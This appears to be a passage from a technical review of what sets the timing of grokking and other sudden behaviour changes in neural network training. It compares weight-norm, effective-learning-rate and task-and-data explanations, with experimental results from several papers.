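The law also correctly predicted no delay between memorization and generalization on sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on a few bits of a longer string. The norm was larger at the end of training than at memorization, and in all 15 runs the network generalized no later than it memorized.

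Other predictions were less accurate. The law predicted that cutting η from 0.001 to 0.0001 would lengthen the delay about tenfold, but the mean onset rose from 1,760 to 100,350 steps, a factor of 57. When the group increased the modulus from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps. Using the measured norms, the law had predicted a much smaller fall, from 1,679 to 1,004. A larger modulus also supplies more training problems, so the norm was not the only thing that changed.

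In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong and colleagues obtained better predictions. They estimated the contraction rate and the final norm at one setting and used them to predict the delays of 26 runs with other values of η and λ. The delays covered a 41-fold range, and the average error was 17.7%, about as large as the variation between seeds. In these experiments the delay was almost exactly proportional to 1/η. When they also varied the architecture and the task, the average error rose to 23.3%, and for modulus 53 it was 67%.

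A good prediction of this kind doesn't show that the norm causes the delay. The 26 runs differed in η and λ, so much of the 41-fold range reflects the factor 1/(ηλ), which is not specific to the weight-norm view.

Truong and colleagues also found that the figure of 690 steps is too low for AdamW. They measured a contraction rate of only about 0.24 times 2ηλ, at which the norm takes about 2,900 steps to halve. The group's earlier paper gives a rate almost three times as high for the same optimizer. Most of the difference probably arises because the earlier fit allowed the norm to level off above zero, as it does when AdamW's updates balance weight decay, and the later fit did not.

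In the same paper, Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm and the direction of the weights must each cross a threshold before the network generalizes. In six runs that grokked, the weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorization by the time the network generalized. The norm fell about four times faster than the direction settled. But if the direction is the slower of the two, it may determine when the network generalizes, and a falling norm may matter mainly because it lets the weights turn faster.

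### Holding the norm in place

In all the runs that grokked, the norm was free to fall, so the fall could have been a by-product of whatever made the network generalize. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues tested this by holding the norm fixed. They trained a two-layer network without normalization on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, using AdamW with λ = 1. Onset is the point when accuracy on unseen problems reaches 90%.

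In the first experiments, the norm was free to change. At the onset it was about 55, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the table. With λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate shifted the onset sevenfold, but the norm at the onset stayed close to 49. This regularity suggests that the norm has to reach a threshold before the network can generalize.

Truong and colleagues then rescaled all the weights after every update, starting at a fixed step after memorization, to hold the total norm at a chosen multiple of its natural value, 54.6. They used 16 seeds, each with the same initial weights and training problems in every condition, and ran each for 30,000 steps. The table gives the median onset at the lowest and highest of their four learning rates.

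| Held norm (natural value = 1) | Onset at η = 0.001 | Onset at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so the natural value is not a threshold, but the norm strongly affected when they generalized. Raising it by about half, from 0.85 to 1.30, delayed the onset of generalization 19-fold at the lower learning rate, while an eightfold change in the learning rate shifted the onset only two- to threefold in most cases. If only the effective learning rate η/‖w‖ mattered, generalization would have taken just 30% more steps at a norm 30% above the natural value, but the onset came almost seven times later. A larger norm also means larger logits in this network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of weight size from that of output size.

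The onset was roughly proportional to e^(αρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the natural norm. A finer sweep over ten norms gave α = 7.64, so each increase of 0.1 in ρ slightly more than doubled the onset. The exponential fitted well up to ρ = 1.25, but at ρ = 1.30 the growth had started to saturate, and the onset was only 69% of the predicted value.

Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with other moduli, using 12 seeds for each condition. The fitted exponent α was 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07 for moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71, and a shared value of about 7.5 fit all four well. They attribute the decline to variation between seeds. Four values would fall in this order by chance only one time in 24, so α may actually decrease as the modulus grows. Saturation was stronger for modulus 41, where the onset at 1.30 was about 39,000 steps instead of the predicted 100,000. For modulus 31,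 networks held at 0.85 memorized the data but had not generalized when the runs ended, so the norm can also be too low.

A one-layer attention network without normalization gave a curve of the same shape, but with an exponent of about 15. A 10% larger norm then delayed the onset almost fivefold. The effect was much weaker with LayerNorm. No theory yet predicts the exponent, so anyone who wanted to schedule a change by holding the norm fixed would first have to measure it for that architecture.

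### Checks on the experiment

The repeated rescaling does not itself seem to have caused the delay, because networks held at their natural norm by the same procedure generalized at about the same time as unconstrained ones. The procedure also let the optimizer move norm between layers, and each layer's share of the total drifted as much as in ordinary training. The delay therefore seems to depend on the total norm.

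Rescaling the weight norm once had almost no effect on the onset. When Truong and colleagues set the norm to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its natural value and then released it, the median onset varied by a factor of only 1.2. Holding the norm at values from 0.90 to 1.15 times natural, a narrower range, changed the onset by a factor of 7.3. This makes sense because a released norm soon returns to its usual path. With ηλ = 0.001, weight decay alone brings the norm from 1.30 back to 1.00 in about 260 steps. Starting with smaller weights also made little difference, for the same reason.

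Another possible explanation is that holding the norm low is just a form of strong regularization. Truong and colleagues accept this for norms below the natural value. When they trained without holding the norm and set λ between 1 and 8, stronger weight decay gave the same combinations of low norm and early onset. They argue that the delays above the natural value are different, because no weight decay setting reaches such high norms. This claim seems too strong, because they also report that free runs with λ = 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the value held in the 1.15 condition.

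### Delay that looks like prevention

At the lowest learning rate, no network held at 1.30 generalized before step 20,000. The group had earlier stopped an experiment at that step and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. But by step 30,000, at least 12 of the 16 seeds had generalized at each learning rate. When the researchers later allowed 160,000 steps, all 12 seeds generalized, the slowest before step 47,000. The attention network also seemed not to generalize when held at 1.15. It hadn't passed 90% accuracy after 30,000 steps, but its median onset was about step 74,000.

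If the delay before a behavior changes grows exponentially with the weight norm, the limit on training steps can easily be mistaken for a threshold in the norm. Suppose the change begins after 4,000 steps at the natural norm, and each extra 10% of norm doubles that time. A 20,000-step run would then miss every onset at norms above about 1.25 times the natural norm, even though nothing special happens to the network there.

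The same problem affects the frozen-norm runs in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. Truong and colleagues froze the norm at memorization in three networks, and none had generalized after 30,000 steps, whereas all three free runs had. But the frozen norm was about 109, more than twice the norm at which free networks generalized, and 30,000 steps are too few to show whether freezing it that high prevents grokking or only delays it. The held-norm experiment went no higher than 1.30, so the network might still never generalize at some higher norm.

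### Why a logarithmic and an exponential law can both hold

The two laws describe different experiments, so they don't conflict. The delay grows logarithmically with the starting norm when the norm is free to fall. Each step removes a fixed fraction of the norm, so doubling the starting norm adds only a fixed number of steps. The delay grows exponentially with the norm when the norm cannot fall and the network has to find the general solution at whatever norm it has.

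These results would fit together if a network could make progress toward the general solution at any norm, but much more slowly at a high one. With an exponent of 7.5, progress at 1.25 times the natural norm would be about six and a half times slower than at the natural norm. A free network would then achieve little until its norm had fallen, so its onset would depend mostly on how long the fall took, which grows with the logarithm of the starting norm. Free networks would also tend to generalize at similar norms, as if there were a threshold.

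This picture is a hypothesis, and Truong and colleagues leave deriving the exponential law to future work. If it is right, the delay law's central assumption, that generalization can't happen until the norm falls, is only an approximation. In a free run, though, generalization usually comes late enough for the approximation to be useful.

### Objections that the norm is only correlated

Several researchers have argued that the norm accompanies grokking without controlling it. Truong and colleagues discuss three such studies:

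- Golechha (2024) found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews at norms outside the expected range. It occurred even without weight decay, while the norm was rising.
- Minegishi and colleagues (2023) extracted sparse subnetworks that generalized sooner than dense networks with the same norm.
- Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking by regularizing for sparsity or low rank instead of a small norm. The norm often grew while the model generalized, and in some cases extra depth produced grokking without any explicit regularization.

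Truong and colleagues reply that their claim is limited to settings where the norm determines the scale of the function the network computes and the task has a solution tied to a particular norm. In those settings, they expect the norm to set the timescale of grokking. Modular addition seems to meet both conditions. On sparse parity, with settings that produced grokking, they found only part of the pattern. The norm at the onset of grokking depended on the amount of training data, and holding the norm high gave the same results as weak weight decay.

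The reply is a reasonable answer to Golechha. If a network can generalize at any norm, as the held-norm experiment showed, then grokking at an unexpected norm is no surprise. Minegishi and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss. It shows that two networks with the same norm can generalize at very different times, so the norm can be a cause of the delay but not the only one. Notsawo and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence against the original view. If a network generalizes while its norm is growing, the time the norm takes to fall cannot determine when generalization happens.

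The delay law also gives an infinite delay when λ = 0, yet Power and colleagues' best-known run generalized without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues point out that in classification the optimizer's own tendencies can cause the change without weight decay, though usually later and less sharply. In regression, as far as they know, grokking requires weight decay. The norm-based delay law is therefore best understood as a theory of training with weight decay, which covers only some cases of grokking.

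The evidence for the delay laws is limited, because the papers on them all have the same lead author and their arithmetic networks have fewer than half a million parameters. Truong and colleagues cite independent support for part of it from Manir and Rupa (2026), who found that five networks grokked at similar norms, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean. Networks with two different activation functions grokked at the same norm even though their delays differed sevenfold. However, Manir and Rupa used one run per configuration and didn't hold the norm fixed, so their result supports the finding that networks grok at similar norms when the norm is free to change, but not the exponential law. Truong and colleagues have released their code and the results for each seed, which should make their fixed-norm experiment easy to repeat.

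### The extension to emergent abilities

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) extended the delay law from memorization to shortcuts in general. A shortcut is a surface feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data. They assume that a solution based on a shortcut has a larger norm than one based on the real structure of the task, so that weight decay slowly moves the network from the first to the second.

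They then proposed an explanation for emergent abilities, which are missing in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If the ratio between the two norms shrinks as models grow, the delay shrinks too. Above a certain size, it becomes shorter than the training run, and the ability seems to appear from nowhere. The proposal leads to four predictions:

- The ratio between the norms of the two solutions should fall as models get larger.
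- Stronger weight decay should let smaller models acquire an ability.
- The weight norm should rise and then fall before performance jumps.
- Abilities should emerge more sharply on tasks where the two solutions have clearly different norms.

Truong and Truong present these as conjectures and tested none of them on language models, but they did test the underlying theory on images. In one experiment, they trained a network on small photographs with colored borders, where the color matched the correct class 95% of the time, and then tested it on photographs without borders. The norm rose and then fell at intermediate levels of weight decay, as they expected. But the delay didn't scale with 1/λ as predicted, either in this experiment or on their datasets of faces and birds.

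A falling norm didn't reliably make the networks stop using the shortcut. With weak weight decay, the norm never fell by more than 1%, and accuracy without borders was between 58% and 69%. With intermediate weight decay, the norm did fall, and accuracy was between 55% and 58%. In two larger networks that differed in their normalization layers, the norm fell by about two thirds, but one reached 78% accuracy and the other only 51%.

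Truong and Truong explain the failed scaling by adding the condition that the norm must closely track which solution the network is using. They added this condition in response to these results, so it needs to be tested on tasks where researchers first check that it holds and then predict the delay.

Truong and Truong's argument about language models is also inconsistent with the theory, because they state there that the shortcut has the lower norm, while the theory assumes it has the higher one. Weight decay would then favor the shortcut, and the formula would give no delay. The derivation also starts from a network that already fits its training data, whereas language models usually finish pretraining with a loss well above zero.

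## The view that the effective learning rate sets the date

On this view, a network generalizes once its updates are large enough, relative to its weights, to change its internal features. The weight norm matters only through that ratio, so shrinking the weights has the same effect as raising the learning rate. A network could then grok while its norm grows, which is hard to explain on the weight-norm view. Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend this view, building on an older account in which grokking is a switch from "lazy" to "rich" training.

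### Lazy and rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network which groks first fits its training data without changing its features. As long as the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. These slopes act as fixed features, and training only finds a way to combine them, as in linear regression. This is lazy training. In rich training, or feature learning, the slopes themselves change. A lazy network can fit every training example and still generalize badly if its initial features don't suit the task.

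Large weights keep training lazy because small changes to them are enough to fit the data. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, a × b, minus the starting value of that product, and training has to raise it from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each weight equals the other weight. If both weights start at 1, they have to grow to 1.41, so each slope changes by 41%. If both start at 10, they only have to grow to 10.05, so each slope changes by 0.5%. If the weights start at 1 but the output is multiplied by 100, each slope also changes by 0.5%.

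Changing the output scale therefore varies laziness without changing the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the output by a constant α and found that a larger α lengthened the delay before generalization. A small enough α removed grokking, on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. They also trained a small network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising.

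Kumar and colleagues' simplest example is a network that has to learn a purely quadratic function. Its initial features suit linear functions better, so it first fits the data partly with a linear function, and the test loss rises. After one or two thousand epochs, the weights begin to line up with the relevant direction, and the test loss falls. They concluded that grokking requires a lazy start, initial features that suit the task poorly, and a training set of intermediate size. With too little data the network never generalizes, and with too much the test loss falls along with the training loss.

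### Why the switch can be sharp

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that such a switch happens in networks with large initial weights and a small weight decay λ. If the initial weights are α times a standard size, the network stays in the lazy regime until about time (1/λ) log α. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch comes at about time 4,600.

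The proof applies to networks whose output grows as a fixed power of the weight norm. In a two-layer network of this kind, doubling all the weights quadruples the output. With α = 100, the switch happens as follows:

1. At the start, the large norm amplifies any change in the direction of the weights about 10,000 times, so a minute turn is enough to fit the data.
2. Weight decay then shrinks the norm exponentially, while the direction hardly changes. Halfway to the switch, the norm has fallen from 100 to 10, and the amplification is about 100.
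3. At time 4,600 the norm is about 1 and there is no amplification left. The network can only keep fitting the data by turning its weights substantially, which changes its features.

The required turn grows exponentially, so nearly all of it happens at the end. This explains why the transition can be short compared with the delay, which the slow slide in Boursier and colleagues' theory does not explain.

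The delay has the same form as the norm-separation delay law, so the two views can predict the same date. They differ on why the norm matters. Lyu and colleagues point out that in these networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes which class the network picks. The same classifiers are therefore available at every norm, so a small norm can't be necessary for representing the general solution, and the norm has to act through the training process.

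The switch does not always improve the network. Lyu and colleagues built a dataset on which the lazy solution generalizes and the later one doesn't. Test accuracy reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

### Doubts about the switch

Some later measurements contradict the idea that features stay fixed until grokking. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, measured the quality of a network's features separately from the final layer that uses them. One measure was how far the features can be compressed at random before the classes become hard to separate. On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, the features improved gradually from early in training, but the final layer adapted to the training examples much faster. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*,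 also found that features changed throughout training. Feature learning before grokking may therefore be slow rather than absent.

Singh and colleagues also found a problem with using output scale to control laziness. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to keep the pace of training comparable across values of α. This works for plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss, but AdamW already cancels most of the effect of α on the size of the updates, so the correction changes the real step size. At α = 0.15, where grokking vanished in Kumar and colleagues' transformer, the rule would raise the learning rate 44-fold. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. Some of the evidence for laziness in transformers may therefore be evidence that the learning rate matters, which would support Lyle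 and colleagues' view.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites proofs that linear models with fixed features can also generalize late, with the same 1/(ηλ) scaling, so a delay does not prove that features changed.

Lyu and colleagues' proof also assumes gradient flow, whose steps are infinitely small, so it can't show the effect of a larger learning rate. The claim that larger steps bring on feature learning needs separate evidence.

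### Normalize-and-Project

To test that claim, researchers need to control the effective learning rate directly. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, introduced a method for this called Normalize-and-Project:

1. Add a normalization layer before every nonlinear function that doesn't already have one.
2. Let the optimizer update the weights as usual.
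3. Multiply each layer's weight matrix by a constant that restores its initial norm.

Because the norm no longer changes, the effective learning rate follows the learning rate schedule, up to a constant factor for each layer. The third step, rescaling, can be done only occasionally. In agents trained to play Atari games, rescaling every 1,000 training steps gave almost the same results as rescaling at every step.

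The trainable gains and offsets of the normalization layers need separate treatment because offsets usually start at zero and so have no initial norm to restore. Lyle and colleagues suggest rescaling gains and offsets jointly, pulling them weakly toward their initial values, or, in short runs, doing neither.

They developed the method for networks that learn a series of tasks and learn more slowly as their weights grow. On Atari, however, agents with a constant effective learning rate often did worse than agents whose weights were free to grow. Decaying the rate linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001 solved the problem. In several games the score rose sharply near the end of the decay, and ending the decay earlier or later often shifted the learning curve in the same direction. The agents apparently needed small steps to learn some parts of these games. In this case, a fall in the effective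 learning rate seems to have determined when scores improved.

### Grokking on demand

In 2025, Lyle and colleagues applied the method to grokking. They trained transformers with a single attention block on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the pairs, for a million steps. Almost all the networks fitted the training data within about a thousand steps. A network that has learned only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter gets about 20% of the test problems right, so accuracy at that level isn't a sign of grokking.

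They first trained networks without normalization layers at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When the weight norm was free to change, a larger weight decay could compensate for a smaller learning rate, and vice versa. Only networks with strong weight decay generalized quickly and consistently across seeds. When the researchers periodically reset the norm to its initial value, networks did so even without strong weight decay, and the strength of weight decay mattered much less.

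Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm alone, determines when the networks generalize. The sweep doesn't establish this, because holding the norm at its initial value also keeps it from growing, so a supporter of the weight-norm view would also expect early generalization. These networks are also not scale-invariant, so the norm affects their outputs as well as how fast they learn. In Truong and colleagues' held-norm experiment, changing the norm shifted the onset of generalization much more than changing the learning rate did.

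Their next experiment is more convincing, because the weight norm stayed fixed while the learning rate changed. They trained networks at a rate too low for grokking, waited for different lengths of time, and then raised the rate over 1,000 steps before letting it decay again. The networks generalized soon after the increase when the rate peaked at 0.01, even if they had already trained for several hundred thousand steps, but not when it peaked at 0.001. Neither a falling weight norm nor anything special about the start of training could have triggered the generalization.

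To check whether features had changed, Lyle and colleagues compared each network with itself a fixed number of steps later. They measured the change in the feature covariance matrix, which records how similar the network's internal representations of each pair of inputs are, and the change in the activation pattern, which records which neurons are active for which inputs. Suppose one input activates only the first of two neurons and another activates only the second, equally strongly. If the neurons swap roles, the activation pattern changes completely, but the covariance matrix stays the same because the inputs' representations are as different as before. If both inputs come to activate the first neuron, both measures change.

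The increase to 0.01 changed the activation patterns substantially, but the increase to 0.001 did not. This fits the view, but the measures show only that features changed, not that they improved.

### Threshold or slower progress

Lyle and colleagues' theory has no threshold, although the contrast between 0.01 and 0.001 suggests one. They model gradients as random noise and calculate how likely an active neuron is to switch off in a single step. The probability is about 0.3% if the step changes the neuron's input by about 1% of its typical size, and about 3% if the change is 10%. Feature change should therefore grow smoothly with the effective learning rate.

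A low learning rate may then delay grokking without preventing it. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) reports that none of five two-layer networks grokked within 600 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. One of them, trained for longer, passed 50% test accuracy at epoch 1,094 and 99% at epoch 1,527. At a rate 50 times higher, the median network passed 50% at epoch 102, about 11 times sooner. If grokking took a fixed amount of effective training time and the norms were equal, it would have come 50 times sooner.

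In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the same four arithmetic operations grokked at all six learning rates the researchers tried, and two more complex operations never did. Within that range, the learning rate therefore doesn't seem to determine whether a task can grok.

Triggering grokking by raising the effective learning rate could help show whether networks progress slowly toward generalization at low rates or make no progress below some threshold. If progress accumulates at low rates, networks trained longer at a low rate should generalize sooner after the increase. If it doesn't, the time from the increase to generalization should be the same however long they trained at the low rate.

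### Where projection stopped generalization

When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to the transformer and repeated the sweep, the networks with projected weights completely failed to generalize, so a high effective learning rate was not enough for generalization.

They trace the failure to attention. The query and key matrices produce scores, which the network converts to shares that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is high when a token draws about equally on all the others and low when it draws almost entirely on one. At the start of training, LayerNorm made the inputs to attention much larger than they would otherwise have been, which made the scores larger and the entropy lower.

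Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 1 and 0, which give shares of 73% and 27%. Tripling the inputs triples both the queries and the keys, so the scores become 9 and 0 and the first token gets 99.99%. A small change in the scores then moves the shares about 1,600 times less than before, so the gradient that would correct the attention pattern almost disappears.

A network with unconstrained weights can soften its attention by shrinking its query and key matrices, but projecting the weights to a fixed norm prevents this. Lyle and colleagues restored generalization by applying weight decay to the gains of the normalization layers, which they call "scale decay". This reduces the inputs to attention while the weight matrices keep their norm. They used the same setup to induce grokking on demand. In common versions of AdamW, a higher learning rate also speeds up weight decay. If theirs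 did, raising the learning rate to 0.01 would also have shrunk the gains faster, and softer attention could explain part of the effect.

Singh and colleagues independently support the explanation. In a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, they applied LayerNorm only to the inputs of the queries and keys. Attention entropy fell, and the network didn't generalize within 10,000 epochs, although the same network without LayerNorm did. Applying LayerNorm to the inputs of the feed-forward block instead gave the fastest generalization of all the variants in their main comparison. The effect of normalization on timing therefore depends on where it is applied.

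The failure limits the view to weights whose norm affects only how fast their direction changes. Here, normalization was applied before the query and key matrices but not after them, so these matrices were not scale-invariant. Their norm controlled how sharp the attention was, and adjusting the learning rate could not substitute for changing that norm.

### Replacing features the network has already learned

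During grokking, a network replaces its random initial features. Lyle and colleagues also tested whether raising the effective learning rate helps a network replace features learned from earlier data. They trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. Networks that start on part of the data usually end up less accurate than networks trained on all of it from the beginning.

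With projected weights and a second rise in the learning rate, called re-warming, final accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network had started with. With free weights, the same schedule changed the features less in the second phase and left a gap in final accuracy. The rise didn't have to coincide exactly with the arrival of new data, but in some settings the gap closed only when the second peak was higher than the first. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that first trained on defective data. Restarting the learning rate almost closed the gap between these networks and those trained on clean data throughout.

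The results were less consistent in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and its training data change with its behavior. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate helped in some Atari games but not in others. When agents updated their networks four times as often as usual, these cycles worked better than constant learning rates in several games, but training sometimes became unstable at the high rates. Stopping after the tenth cycle and continuing at a low rate largely fixed the instability. So even if a high effective learning rate helps an agent learn new features, it can be too high for the agent to keep what it has learned.

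### Predictions about learning-rate schedules

If this view is right, behavior should be most likely to change when the learning rate schedule changes. During a warmup or re-warming, the steps become large enough to replace features. During a decay, they become small enough for the network to refine what it has learned, as in the Atari games whose scores jumped late. Raising the learning rate could also remove an existing behavior, since it makes all features easier to overwrite.

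The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence about learning rate decay in language models. While training a model with 8 billion parameters, the developers copied it at three different points and lowered the learning rate in each copy. In every copy, test scores rose quickly after the decay began, so the timing of the improvement followed the learning rate schedule. Scores also rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate later in training, after about 10 trillion tokens, especially on reasoning and school mathematics problems. However, lowering the learning rate generally reduces the loss, so higher scores need not mean that the model acquired a new ability at that moment.

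The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a sudden change without any such cue. For the first trillion tokens, a model with 1.9 billion parameters scored about 27 and 26 on two multiple-choice exams, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Over the next 200 billion tokens, its scores rose to about 36 and 33. The learning rate had not begun to decay and the mix of training data had not changed, and the developers have no firm explanation. The effective learning rate could still have drifted as the weight norm changed. Liu and colleagues found that the effective learning rate predicts a language model's loss better than the learning rate alone. Without a record of the norm, a constant learning rate does not rule out the view.

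## The view that the task and its data set the date

On this view, the task and its data mainly determine when a change happens, and the learning rate, weight decay and weight norm only affect how fast the network learns. Faster learning brings every stage forward by the same factor, but a harder task or a smaller dataset requires more training at any speed.

The simplest evidence comes from training the same kind of network on different tasks. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained one-layer transformers on several tasks with the same optimizer settings. On average, the networks generalized after about 14,000 steps on addition modulo 97, 22,000 on multiplication and 4,400 on combining permutations of five objects. The permutation networks were fastest even though they trained on 10% of the possible problems,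 compared with 20% for arithmetic. The effect of norm control also depends on the task, since constraining the weights to a sphere fails on permutation tasks.

### Hidden progress

Barak and colleagues (2022), working on sparse parity, and Nanda and colleagues (2023), working on modular addition, found measures inside the network that improve steadily while test accuracy is flat. This hidden progress would help explain why a harder task lengthens the wait. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm their transformer learned, which represents numbers as waves and adds them with trigonometric identities. In their account, the network first memorizes the training problems, then builds the general algorithm alongside the memorized answers, and finally loses the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase.

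Truong and colleagues use a measure of this kind called Fourier alignment. Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 96 + 2 gives 1. Waves such as cos(2πks/97), where s is the correct answer and k is a whole number, repeat in step with this clock. The measure shows how closely the network's internal representations follow such waves:

1. Run 512 training problems through the network and record the 128 activations that enter the last layer.
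2. Find the ten directions in which these activations vary most.
3. Compare the values along each direction with 96 waves (a sine and a cosine for each k from 1 to 48), and keep the strongest correlation.
4. Average the ten correlations.

At the start of training, the score was 0.115, about what the best of 96 correlations over 512 problems would be by chance. It reached about 0.25 by step 200, when the network had nearly fitted its training data, and then rose to about 0.62 by the time the network generalized, at step 14,260 on average. Test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of steps during this rise.

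Hidden progress explains how a gradual process can end in a sudden jump, but it is compatible with all three views, because larger steps or smaller weights could speed up that progress. The onset also varied widely with the same task and settings, from 9,200 to 26,500 steps across five runs that differed only in their random seed. The alignment score at the onset ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the networks did not generalize at a fixed score.

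### The fit over 384 configurations

The most systematic evidence on how much each factor matters comes from Kataria, who trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined three widths, four shares of the table, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. Among the 297 runs that generalized, the onset was roughly proportional to

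width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64.

This formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the onset (R² = 0.73). The exponent for data was similar on the two tasks, −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

| Factor | Range tested | Doubling it multiplies the onset by | Speedup over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
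| Width | 128 to 512 | 0.83 | 1.5 times |
| Share of the table used for training | 30% to 97% | 0.24 | 11 times |
| Learning rate η | 0.001 to 0.03 | 0.71 | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 to 3 | 0.64 | 8.8 times |

Kataria concludes that data are the dominant factor. That is true per doubling, and it is the best quantitative support for the task-and-data view. But the optimizer also has a substantial effect on the onset, because the learning rate and weight decay can vary over orders of magnitude, while the training data cannot exceed 100% of the table. Over the ranges that Kataria tested, the learning rate and weight decay together change the onset about 48-fold, compared with 11-fold for data. Weight decay also had the strongest rank correlation with the onset, at −0.52, compared with −0.41 for data.

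The fit probably understates that share because it leaves out the 59 unfinished runs, most of which had weak weight decay. Nearly all runs with λ of 1 or more generalized, but fewer than 60% did at λ = 0.1. Leaving out the slowest runs makes weak weight decay look less harmful than it was. Kataria also fitted a survival model that includes the unfinished runs, and the four factors had effects in the same directions.

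Kataria measures onset in steps from the start of training, and six of the 20 runs whose weight norm Kataria tracked had hardly any delay after memorization. The formula therefore partly describes how fast networks learn in general, as well as how long grokking takes.

### Induction heads

Language models provide a second source of evidence for the task-and-data view. An induction head is an attention circuit that copies earlier patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the circuit makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. This takes two attention layers. In the first, each token takes in information about the token before it, so "Lovelace" now includes information about "Ada". In the second, the later "Ada" uses that information to attend to "Lovelace", and the model predicts "Lovelace" next.

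Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly and very early in training, in models of every size with at least two layers. They argued that these heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later attributed learning from a few examples in the input to a different set of heads. Still, if the data determine when a behavior appears, we would expect the timing to depend little on model size, as it does for induction heads.

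Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, turned this into an equation. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence (the context size), induction heads begin to form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) steps.

They fitted the equation to 35 models, most of which they had trained themselves, with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size made no measurable difference. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives about 2,800 steps, and the observed average over three seeds was about 3,200. For 512 sequences of the same length, it gives about 780, and the observed average was about 810. The onset varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of roughly 2% to 16% in the six configurations they repeated.

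Aoyama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed onset when they measured both in tokens. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because both quantities include the number of tokens per step, which varied several thousandfold between models. A fairer test is predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit, where the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

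Whether the onset counts as earlier also depends on the unit of measurement. Doubling the batch size makes the onset 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens.

The equation supports the task-and-data view less directly than it seems to, because batch size is a training setting and a larger batch affects the optimizer by making the gradient less noisy. Aoyama and colleagues also changed the data, by varying the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the heads form more steeply but had no clear effect on the onset. In partly artificial text, heads never formed if a repeated token had only a 10% chance of being followed by the same token as before. In these experiments, the amount of text per step determined when the heads formed, while the patterns in the data determined whether they formed and how steeply.

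### Onset time from first principles

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the onset from the task alone. Their model receives N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to produce its label. They simplified the transformer and proved that, if all weights start at zero, training changes only 19 independent quantities. Experiments showed that three of these are enough for an induction head. Muşat and colleagues proved that the three develop in a fixed order:

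1. Untrained attention averages over the whole context, and the correct label makes up only about 1/N of this average. The output layer learns to pass the average on, in a time proportional to N.
2. The second attention layer learns to pick out the correct label. It depends on the untrained first layer, whose signal is also proportional to 1/N, so its gradient is proportional to 1/N² and learning takes a time proportional to N².
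3. With these two parts in place, the gradient for the first attention layer is strong, and the circuit is soon complete.

Doubling the number of pairs therefore quadruples the time to onset. The last step is also why the circuit seems to appear suddenly after a long wait.

The proof assumes gradient flow with a learning rate of one. Any other constant rate would change the network's speed proportionally but not its path, which makes this a pure case of the task-and-data view. The result may not carry over to Adam, because the quadratic law arises from gradients that shrink as the context gets longer, and Adam largely removes the effect of gradient size on its updates.

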